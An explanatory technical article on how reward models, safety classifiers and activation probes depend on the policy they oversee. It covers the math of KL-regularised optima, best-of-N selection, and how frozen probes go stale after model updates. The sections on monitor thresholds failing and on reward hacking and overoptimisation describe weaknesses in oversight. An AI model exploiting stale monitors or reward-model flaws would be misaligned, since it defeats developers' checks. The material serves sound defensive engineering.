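# Updating reward models and monitors without retraining the policy they oversee

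## What are the separately trained parts, and how do they depend on one another?

A language model that answers the public has usually gone through several rounds of training, and it usually runs alongside other trained models. Researchers call the model that writes the answers (or, in an agent, takes the actions) the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. During training, a reward model scores the policy's answers. Monitors run while the policy is in use and flag anything that looks harmful. The two kinds discussed here are safety classifiers and activation probes. A safety classifier labels the text going into or coming out of the policy. An activation probe is a much smaller classifier whose input is the policy's activations, the numbers the network computes to produce its next word.

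Developers rarely replace all of these parts at once. They may ship a new version of the policy and keep an old probe, or find a flaw in the reward model and retrain only that model. Whether the rest of the system still works afterwards depends on how the parts are connected, and most of those connections come from how developers build the parts.

### The order of building

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is the usual example because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documented each step. The starting point was GPT-3, a pretrained base model, which is a network trained only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning,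 produced the first version of the policy.

Next, contractors produced preference data by ranking between four and nine model answers to the same prompt. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The reward model's training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that developers collect rankings because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Even so, the InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

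To make the reward model, the researchers took the supervised model, removed the final layer that turns its internal state into word probabilities, and trained what remained to output a single number for a prompt and an answer. The basic design has lasted. The reward models in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) start from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and add a layer that converts the representation of the answer's last token into a score. (A representation is the vector of activations by which a network encodes an input at a given layer.)

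The training rule comes from the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_c$ for the answer that the labeller chose, $y_r$ for the rejected one and $r$ for the reward model's score. The probability of that choice is then

$$P(y_c \text{ beats } y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

and training lowers the loss

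$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If a reward model scores the chosen answer 2 and the rejected one 1, it gives the chosen answer a 0.73 probability of being preferred, and the loss is 0.31. If it scores the rejected answer one point higher instead, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores back towards the labeller's order. Lambert points out that only differences between scores count, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and a raw score of 3 from an old reward model need not mean the same thing as a 3 from its replacement. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores until the contractors' demonstrations averaged zero.

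In reinforcement learning, the policy generates answers to a set of prompts and the reward model scores them. An optimiser then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, while a KL penalty limits how far the policy's output distribution drifts from the supervised model's.

In practice, these steps don't run strictly in sequence. The reward model starts from the supervised model, but Ouyang and colleagues chose which supervised model to keep by its score from a reward model. They also used the reward model to initialise the value function, a network that estimates during reinforcement learning how much reward is still to come. The last steps can also repeat. Labellers compare answers from the current best policy, and their comparisons are used to train a new reward model, which is then used to train a new policy. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from supervised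 models, and some came from policies already trained with reinforcement learning.

By 2026, according to Lambert, leading models go through many rounds of training. For DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, the developers sampled answers from a version near the end of reinforcement learning, filtered them, and fine-tuned on a set of about 800,000 examples. Some newer recipes train several specialist models (nine for Kimi K3) and then distil them into one. Much of the reward in such pipelines comes from automatic checks, such as checking a mathematical answer, rather than from a learned reward model. When a learned reward model is used, it can influence the final model without ever having scored that model's own answers.

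Monitors are added to the system at deployment. Llama Guard, for example, is a language model that Meta fine-tuned to classify the safety of prompts and responses. A linear activation probe is far simpler. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score, which takes little extra compute because the policy computes the activations anyway. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, fitted such probes to the activations at the last token of the prompt, at one chosen layer, with at most 1,000 labelled prompts per task for training and testing combined. Probes are also used in products. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, cite a statement by Kramár and colleagues that their findings informed the misuse probes in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini.

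### Run-time and training-time dependence

These parts can be connected in two ways. One is at run time, when one part takes another's output as its input. For example, a safety classifier takes the policy's text, and a probe takes its activations. A reward model can also be used at run time. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes training with rewards, which changes the policy's weights, from inference with rewards, which leaves them unchanged. In the second case, the system might generate several answers and return the one with the highest score.

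During training, one part affects another's weights or supplies its data. The InstructGPT reward model started with the supervised model's weights and was trained on comparisons between answers, most of which the supervised model had generated. The reward model's scores were then used to update the policy's weights.

When a run-time link connects two parts, a change to one affects the other immediately, and disconnecting the part ends its influence. With a training link, a change has no immediate effect. For example, if developers replace a reward model that they use only for training, the replacement doesn't by itself change the policy's answers. Nor does removing the old reward model undo its influence, which is already in the policy's weights.

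OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an example of this. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often in their metaphors. Staff traced the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without either word. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. The reward applied only to answers generated with the Nerdy prompt, but during training the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers generated without it. Some of the models' outputs that mentioned these creatures had also been included in supervised fine-tuning data.

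OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 still had the habit because it had begun training before anyone found the cause and had already learned from the signal's results, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding product, to suppress it. The company is reporting on its own models and says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer, but it did identify a specific reward signal, count the behaviour over training, and find the offending words in the next model's data.

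The table shows how the four most important parts depend on one another, assuming each is a separate network and nobody has used a monitor's flags to train the policy.

| Part | Reads | Trained on | When the policy changes | When the reward model changes | When a monitor changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Text of the prompt | General text, demonstrations, its own scored answers | – | Nothing until the next training run | Weights unaffected; the system blocks different text |
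| Reward model | Text of the prompt and answer | Comparisons of answers, often from earlier policies | Same scoring rule, but the answers may differ from those in its data | – | No direct effect |
| Safety classifier | Text of the prompt or answer | Text with harmful or harmless labels | Same rule, but the mix of text may shift | Nothing until a retrained policy writes different text | No direct effect |
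| Activation probe | Activations at a chosen layer | Activations of one policy version on labelled prompts | The same prompt now gives different activations | Nothing until retraining alters the activations | No direct effect |

A reward model or a safety classifier gives a fixed sentence the same score whichever policy wrote it. A probe, in the bottom row, may score even a fixed prompt differently when the policy changes, because its input is the policy's internal activations. Duan notes that text-level classifiers are easier to reuse across models but cannot read a model's internal state, while probes can read it but are tied to one checkpoint.

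### Measuring whether a monitor still works

A part is frozen if developers leave it unchanged while they update another, and stale if that update has made it less accurate. Duan counts a fall in AUROC of 0.05 or more as a large drop, and considers a probe with an AUROC below 0.70 no longer fit for use. By criteria like these, fine-tuning the policy often makes a frozen probe stale, while quantisation (storing the weights at lower precision) rarely does. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also reports this difference.

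AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking gives 1 and random scores give about 0.5. Suppose a probe scores five harmless prompts at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and four harmful ones at 5, 7, 8 and 9. There are 20 pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. The harmful prompt scores higher in every pair except the one with the harmless 6 and the harmful 5, so the AUROC is 19/20, or 0.95.

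To act on the scores, the developer needs a threshold, and the monitor flags any prompt that scores at or above it. With a threshold of 6, the probe flags three of the four harmful prompts and one of the five harmless ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts flagged, is 20%.

If an update to the policy raises every score by 3 while the probe and threshold stay frozen, the harmless prompts score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 9, and the harmful ones 8, 10, 11 and 12. The order has not changed, so the AUROC is still 0.95. But three of the five harmless prompts now reach the threshold, so the false-positive rate is 60%. If the update had instead lowered every score by 3, the AUROC would still be 0.95, but the probe would flag none of the harmless prompts and only one of the four harmful ones.

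Real model updates can cause many more false alarms while barely changing AUROC. In the largest rise that Shire and Kim measured, a threshold set to flag 1% of harmless prompts flagged 1.01% before the model changed and 15.12% after. On a million harmless prompts a day, that would raise false alarms from roughly 10,000 to 150,000. AUROC moved by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons, so a developer who checked only AUROC would have missed the problem.

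### Why developers want separate updates

Cost is the simplest reason not to rerun the whole training pipeline when updating a smaller part would fix the problem. Lambert says that getting the most out of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands of dollars, or millions. A smaller contract, at around $500,000, might deliver data in weekly batches over six weeks, and teams expect to discard a larger share of the early batches than of the later ones. For subjects in demand, such as mathematics and coding, buyers have to book labellers weeks ahead. The computing bill for training is extra. A linear probe, by contrast, needs only a thousand or so labelled prompts and one pass of each through the policy.

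Developers also need to respond quickly, because someone who finds a new way to talk a model into dangerous help will not wait for the next training run. The monitor is the part they can most plausibly change in the meantime. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google, argues that changes in the outside world happen in real time and that the response must too, preferably without waiting for a person to answer an alert. The systems it describes selected advertisements and filtered spam, so it supports the general point but doesn't show how fast anyone can update a safety classifier.

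Developers would also like to avoid re-testing the whole system each time they change one part. Strict interfaces make this partly possible in ordinary software. If a component still meets its specification for inputs and outputs, engineers can rewrite its internals without changing the components around it. Sculley and colleagues argued that machine learning erodes such boundaries, because a learned component's behaviour depends on data and cannot be fully specified in advance. They called this the CACE principle, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". For example, if the distribution of one input to a model shifts, the weights on all the other inputs may change when the model is next trained.

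Several of the paper's examples apply to policies and monitors with little change. An upstream model may be badly calibrated, and the model that uses its output will have learned to compensate, so correcting the upstream model without notice makes the downstream model worse. Engineers may also stack one model on another to correct its errors, and improving the first model can then make the combination worse. The same can happen with a classifier tuned to catch one policy's typical mistakes. The paper also notes that a manually set threshold may no longer be valid after a model updates on new data.

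The paper draws on engineering experience and reports no experiments. Its slogan, taken literally, is too strong for the system described here, because a new safety classifier does not change any of the policy's weights. But the paper is right that an improvement in one part is no evidence about the parts that depend on it.

The remedy that Sculley and colleagues propose for unstable inputs fits activation probes less well. They advise keeping a frozen copy of an unstable input until engineers have vetted the new version, and they accept that the copy will become somewhat stale and that several versions must be maintained. An activation probe's unstable input is the policy itself, so following the advice would mean holding back the policy update. Developers who freeze the probe and ship the new policy do the reverse, since they change the input and leave the part that relies on it unchanged.

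## When does a new reward model make the existing policy out of date?

When developers replace a reward model that they use only in training, the policy keeps the behavior it learned from the old scores. It is out of date to the extent that training on the new scores would have produced a different policy. For training with a KL penalty, a short calculation gives the optimal policy for any reward, and so shows how much a new reward would change it.

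### The policy that a reward leads to

Take a single prompt $x$, and write $\pi(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the policy gives answer $y$. The reference model, usually the supervised model from which training started, gives the same answer with probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The penalty uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\mathrm{KL}(p, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

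which is zero when $p$ and $q$ are the same distribution and positive otherwise. Training tries to maximise the average score minus the penalty:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it move further for the sake of the score. Because $r/\beta$ is the logarithm of $e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can go inside the logarithm of the penalty:

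$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}.$$

The terms under the fraction line don't add up to one across answers. Dividing them by their total, $Z(x)$, gives a proper probability distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

and the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi^*).$$

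The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimum. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives this derivation and credits the result to earlier work.

Suppose the reference gives three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta$ is 1. The multipliers $e^{r/\beta}$ are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, so the products are 0.5, 0.82 and 1.48, which add up to 2.79. Dividing each product by that total gives the optimal policy's probabilities, about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. Each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's probability relative to the other answers by 2.72. An answer with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability under the optimal policy, however high its score.

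### Reward changes that make no difference

If a new reward model adds an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, the optimal policy doesn't change. Every product in the formula is multiplied by the same factor, $e^{f(x)/\beta}$, and so is their total, so the factor cancels. A replacement could score every answer to a chemistry question five points higher, and every poem two points lower, and the optimal policy would be the same. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) notes that comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine a reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt, so preference data can't reveal such a change. The offset can still affect training, because uncentred scores can make the policy's updates noisy and learning unstable, as Rafailov and colleagues point out.

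Rescaling the reward does change the optimum if $\beta$ stays fixed. Multiplying the reward by $c$ has the same effect as dividing $\beta$ by $c$, since only their ratio appears in the formula. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) therefore treats $\beta$ as part of the reward. If the three scores double to 0, 2 and 4, the probability of C rises from 0.53 to 0.80. However, developers often adjust $\beta$ during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) mentions. If the target is met exactly, doubling the reward doubles $\beta$ and leaves the policy unchanged.

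An older, more general version of the first result covers reinforcement learning tasks with many steps. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that a designer can give every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, without changing which policy is best. They also showed that any other added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so a designer would need to know more about the environment to be sure that such a reward leaves the best policy unchanged.

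For text, the result reduces to the prompt-only one. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe generation as a sequence of steps in which the state is the text so far and each action adds a token. With $\gamma = 1$, the amounts added to the reward are $\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$, then $\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)$, and so on. The middle terms cancel, so if the potential is zero at the end of the answer, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on the prompt $s_0$. A bonus for partial progress through a proof is therefore harmless if it is subtracted again in later steps. A bonus that is never subtracted, such as a tenth of a point for every sentence with a citation, changes the answer's total score and so changes the optimum.

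*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out exactly which reward changes preserve a policy. If the objective is reward alone, any change that keeps the best actions best preserves the policy, including any positive rescaling. If the objective also rewards randomness, the sizes of the rewards matter too, and far fewer changes preserve the policy. This second objective is close to the one used for language models, and *REAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two match once $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ is counted as part of the reward.

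One of the harmless changes that Skalse and colleagues list, altering the rewards for individual outcomes while keeping their average the same, matters for agents because their tools can change. Suppose an agent calls a tool that succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 0.5 either way, so both lead to the same policy. If the tool later succeeds only one time in ten, the averages become 0.1 and 0.5, and the two rewards may favour different actions. Two reward models that were interchangeable for an agent can therefore stop being interchangeable when its tools change, even if both models stay the same.

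### How far the new optimum moves

Now let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the optimum for the old reward $r_{\text{old}}$ and $\pi_{\text{new}}$ the optimum for its replacement $r_{\text{new}}$, with the same reference and the same $\beta$. Writing out the formula for each and dividing one by the other removes the reference:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r_{\text{new}}(x,y) - r_{\text{old}}(x,y))/\beta}.$$

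The change from the old policy to the new optimum depends only on the difference between the two reward models' scores. In principle, a system could apply that difference during generation without changing the policy's weights.

The cost of keeping the old policy comes from the last form of the objective. Under the new reward, $J(\pi)$ falls short of its maximum by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{new}})$, so the old policy loses

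$$\beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}, \pi_{\text{new}})$$

per prompt, in units of the new reward. *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) proves the same identity for any policy, whether or not it was ever an optimum.

Suppose that, of the three earlier answers, C contains an invented citation that raised its score under the old reward model. The new reward model scores A, B and C at 0, 1 and 0.

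| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Old reward | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Old policy | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| New reward | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| New optimum | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.13 |

Only C's score changed, by −2, so its probability shrinks by a factor of $e^{-2}$, or 0.135, before rescaling. A and B grow because the probabilities must still add up to one, and their ratio to each other stays the same. The loss is

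$$0.18 \log\tfrac{0.18}{0.33} + 0.29 \log\tfrac{0.29}{0.54} + 0.53 \log\tfrac{0.53}{0.13} \approx 0.45.$$

That is large for rewards between 0 and 1. The old policy receives an average new reward of 0.29 and a penalty of 0.32 for its distance from the reference, for a total of −0.03. The untrained reference receives 0.30 and no penalty, so by the new standard the old training made the policy worse.

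Developers can estimate the loss before they train anything. Substituting the first result into the second, with $\Delta$ for $r_{\text{new}} - r_{\text{old}}$ and averages taken over the old policy's own answers, gives

$$\text{loss} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\big[e^{\Delta/\beta}\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Delta].$$

So estimating the loss only requires sampling answers from the old policy and scoring each one with both reward models. When the differences between the two scores are small compared with $\beta$, the loss is roughly the variance of those differences divided by $2\beta$. A new reward model makes the policy out of date when the difference between its scores and the old model's varies across answers to the same prompt.

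The estimate is better at finding bad habits that the new reward model penalizes than good answers that the old policy has nearly stopped giving. Suppose the old policy gives some answer once in 10,000 tries, and the new reward model scores it 12 points higher than the old one did. With $\beta = 1$ and no other differences between the reward models, that answer produces a loss of about 2.8, but a thousand samples would miss it about nine times out of ten.

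The choice of reference policy also matters if developers continue training the old policy. If they measure the KL penalty from the old policy and train on the full new reward, the optimum is proportional to $\pi_{\text{old}}\, e^{r_{\text{new}}/\beta}$, which is the same as $\pi_{\text{ref}}\, e^{(r_{\text{old}} + r_{\text{new}})/\beta}$. This is the best policy for the sum of the two rewards, so the old reward model's mistakes still count in full. In the example, C's probability would be 0.35 instead of falling to 0.13.

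Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Policy Gradient*, reach the same sum by starting with a trained policy and an additional requirement. They show that a KL penalty measured from that policy implicitly includes its original reward, provided that the policy is an exact optimum with a matching $\beta$. This is useful when the new reward is an addition, because developers don't need the old reward model. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) uses a related method, residual Q-learning, because it needs only the old policy and the added reward. When the new reward model is a correction, developers should either measure the penalty from the original reference or train on the difference between the two scores. The second option requires keeping the old reward model, or at least its scores.

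### Why benchmark accuracy doesn't measure the move

Preference benchmarks count how often a reward model scores the answer people preferred above another answer to the same prompt. This measures the order of the scores, but the optimal policy depends on their sizes.

Suppose a replacement reward model raises C's score from 2 to 5 and leaves A and B at 0 and 1. Every pair keeps its order, so the new model has the same accuracy as the old one. But the new optimal policy gives C a probability of 0.96, up from 0.53, and the loss from keeping the old policy is 0.82, nearly twice the loss in the invented-citation example, where the order did change.

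A new reward model can also reverse the ranking of answers while barely changing their probabilities. If three answers' scores change from 0, 0.01 and 0.02 to 0.02, 0.01 and 0, the order of all three pairs flips. Accuracy on those pairs could fall from 100% to zero, but no answer's probability would change by as much as one percentage point.

Skalse and colleagues explain that if labellers never made mistakes, their comparisons would show only the order of the rewards, not the distances between them. Under the Bradley-Terry model, labellers disagree more often when two answers are close in quality, so the rate of disagreement shows how far apart the rewards are. A reward model can learn those distances from enough data, and its training loss depends on them, but its accuracy score depends only on the order. The result assumes unlimited data and labellers whose errors fit the Bradley-Terry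 model exactly, so real reward models will get some distances wrong.

A benchmark can also mislead because of where its answers come from. A lemma in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) shows that a reward model can have a small average error on the reference policy's answers and still be badly wrong about which of two policies is better. Suppose one policy gives a certain answer half the time, another never gives it, and the reference gives it once in 10,000 tries. If the reward model's only error is 10 points on that answer, its root-mean-square error over the reference's answers is just 0.1, but the comparison between the two policies shifts by 5 points. A test set drawn from the reference would probably not include the answer.

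Accuracy is also a poor guide to how quickly a policy will learn from the new scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that training is slow when the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, even if it ranks those answers perfectly. For example, scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.02 put A, B and C in the same order as 0, 1 and 2, but their variance under the reference is 10,000 times smaller. A policy can therefore learn more slowly from a more accurate reward model. The spread of scores also depends on which answers the policy gives, so the best reward model for one starting policy may not be the best for another.

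Han and colleagues apply similar reasoning to collecting training data. They choose which pairs to send to labellers by the expected effect on the final policy, rather than treating accurate preference estimates as the goal. In their experiments on film reviews and assistant dialogues, this made better use of a fixed number of labels than common ways of picking pairs. A developer with a candidate reward model can do the equivalent by scoring the current policy's own answers with the old and new models and looking at the spread of the differences.

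### Policies that contain their own reward

Some policies have no separate reward model to replace. Rearranging the formula for the optimum gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. Rafailov and colleagues used this to build direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on labelled comparisons without a reward model or reinforcement learning. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss is

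$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the score replaced by the policy's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In the example, the old policy's implicit rewards for A, B and C are about −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97, which are the old rewards of 0, 1 and 2, each minus 1.03.

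In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did about as well as the usual pipeline or better. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries of Reddit posts over human-written ones about 61% of the time. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for this task, reached 57% at its best setting.

This simplicity makes problems harder to fix. If developers discover that the preference data rewarded invented citations, they have no reward model to retrain and test separately first, so they have to correct the data and train the policy again. The implicit reward is also a ratio between two models' output probabilities, so any later change to the policy's probabilities changes the reward. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the KL constraint, too, enters only through the reference model, so developers who want to recover the scores later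 must keep a copy of that model.

Developers can still move a DPO policy to an external reward model. The old scores in the update formula come from the log-probabilities of the policy and its reference, so developers can compute the difference between new and old scores without having trained an old reward model. Zhang and colleagues use a similar idea at run time, scoring candidate answers from a model's own log-probabilities to give a user's stated preferences more weight.

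### Where trained policies depart from the formulas

Real training only approximates the optimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes PPO as one approximate optimiser for the objective, whose result also depends on sampling and on how the algorithm assigns credit to each part of an answer. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance from the reference. A policy whose training stopped early may not match the optimum the formula gives for the $\beta$ in its configuration file.

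The formula for the loss, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{new}})$, is exact for any policy, however badly trained. But the update formula and the shortcut for estimating the loss from score differences both assume that the old policy was optimal for the old reward. If it wasn't, multiplying by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$ carries the old shortfall into the new policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that existing policies may be neither optimal nor trained with a known coefficient. Developers can check how close a policy is to the optimum by taking two answers to the same prompt and comparing the gap in reward with the gap in $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The two gaps are equal at the optimum.

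The derivation also treats each prompt separately, but a network uses the same weights for all prompts, so a reward that applies to one kind of prompt can change answers to others. This happened at OpenAI, where training rewarded goblin metaphors in one personality and they spread beyond it.

In the exact formula, the new optimum depends only on the reference policy, the new reward and $\beta$, so the old reward has no effect. There is good reason to expect an effect in practice, though this is an argument from how training works, not an experimental result. Reinforcement learning can directly reinforce only answers that the policy gives. Suppose the old reward model wrongly scored a good answer 14 points below the alternatives. With $\beta = 1$, the old policy's odds of giving that answer are less than a millionth of the reference's. If training continues from the old policy, a run that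 samples tens of thousands of answers to that prompt will almost certainly never produce this one, so the new reward model can't correct the old one's mistake. Starting again from the reference avoids the problem but requires repeating the whole reinforcement-learning run.

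## Can a new reward model take effect without retraining the policy?

Developers can use a new reward model as soon as they finish it by having it choose or steer the policy's answers at run time. This takes extra computation for every answer, and the system can only return answers that the frozen policy already has some chance of giving. Wu's survey separates methods that rank finished answers from methods that guide decoding, in which the policy writes an answer one token at a time.

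### Best-of-N sampling

In best-of-N sampling, the policy writes $N$ answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. Developers can therefore change the reward model without retraining the policy.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact effect on the policy's output when no two answers have the same score. Let $F(y)$ be the chance that one sample scores no higher than answer $y$, and $F^-(y)$ the chance that it scores strictly lower. Then best-of-N returns $y$ with probability

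$$\pi^{(N)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N.$$

In the invented-citation example, the old policy gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53, and the new reward model scores them 0, 1 and 0. Best-of-N returns B if at least one sample is B, so with $N = 4$ its probability is $1 - 0.71^4$, or 0.75. If the system breaks ties at random, A and C split the remaining probability in their old proportions, and C, the answer with the invented citation, falls from 0.53 to 0.19. With $N = 16$, B's probability is 0.996, far above the 0.54 that the optimal policy would give it. Best-of-N has no $\beta$, so $N$ alone controls how strongly the new reward changes the output probabilities.

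Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. A new reward model that reverses the order of three nearly equal top scores would barely affect a policy trained on it, but it would change which answer best-of-N returns. Accuracy on preference benchmarks is therefore more informative for best-of-N than for training. Reward models rank answers differently quite often. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared how public reward models ranked ten answers to each of 300 prompts, all generated by Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. Two of the reward models, UltraRM-13B and Skywork-Qwen, ordered 40% of pairs differently and shared a top answer on only 20% of prompts, so swapping one for the other in a best-of-10 system would change the answer about 80% of the time.

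Beirami and colleagues proved that best-of-N moves the output by a KL divergence of at most $\log N - (N-1)/N$ from the policy it samples. Researchers often state this upper bound as the exact value. The bound is 1.84 for $N = 16$ and 5.9 for $N = 1{,}000$, but if a policy has two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69, however large $N$ becomes. If no answer has a probability above $\delta$, the bound exceeds the true divergence by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$, so it is close when every answer is improbable. This is usually the case for long answers but not for yes-or-no answers. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives matching bounds for other measures of distance. All these bounds apply to the distance from the sampled policy, so they leave out how far training had already moved that policy.

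Slow growth in $N$ protects the policy's existing abilities, but it also limits what a new reward can achieve. An answer that the policy gives with probability $p$ turns up at least once in $N$ samples with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^N.$$

If the policy produces a good answer with probability $p = 0.001$, then $N = 16$ samples have about a 1.6% chance of including it. A 50% chance would take 693 samples. If training on the old reward model taught the policy to avoid a good answer, best-of-N will rarely have that answer among its samples to select.

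### Overoptimisation without training

The same formula applies to answers that the reward model overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that raises its score above that of every good answer. Best-of-16 returns a flawed answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 63% of the time. More samples make the output worse, even though nobody has trained the policy on the faulty scores.

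*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reports this pattern on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The accuracy of ordinary best-of-N rose and then fell as $N$ grew. The paper's remedy, called caution, adapts the reinforcement learning principle of pessimism, which treats an answer as worse than its score suggests when the score is likely to be unreliable. With caution, accuracy kept improving as $N$ grew. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites a proof that best-of-N overoptimises when $N$ is large, and studies a softer version that developers can set anywhere between taking an ordinary sample and taking the top-scoring one.

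Best-of-N can also work without a reward model. Zhang and colleagues score each answer with the policy's own probabilities, computed with and without the user's stated preference $u$:

$$S(y) = (1-\lambda) \log \pi(y \mid x) + \lambda \log \pi(y \mid x, u).$$

In one example, a user wants enjoyable ways to study mathematics but dislikes games. At $\lambda = 1$ the score is the ordinary log-probability, and at $\lambda = 2$ the preference's effect on the score doubles. Developers can change $\lambda$ for each request, but they can only strengthen a preference the policy already responds to.

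### Guiding each token

Guiding the policy as it writes can favour a rare answer from its first token. Suppose the policy gives an answer with probability 0.001, and the new reward model scores it 7 points higher than the old one did. If no other score changes and $\beta = 1$, the new optimum gives that answer a probability of 52%. Perfect guidance would match that probability, while best-of-16 would return the answer at most 1.6% of the time.

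The formula for the optimum, however, applies to whole answers. To follow it one token at a time, the system would have to multiply each candidate token's probability by the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over every way the frozen policy might finish the answer. Nobody can compute that average exactly for a long text, so each method approximates it.

An ordinary reward model is a poor substitute because it was trained on complete answers. "Some people claim the Moon landings were faked, but" would be a bad complete answer, even though a good answer could start that way. ARGS (Alignment as Reward-Guided Search) nevertheless uses an ordinary reward model to score partial answers. It adds each of the policy's most likely next tokens to the text so far and runs the reward model on each result. *GenARM* (Xu, Sehwag and colleagues, 2024) found that ARGS often wrote gibberish as its answers grew longer.

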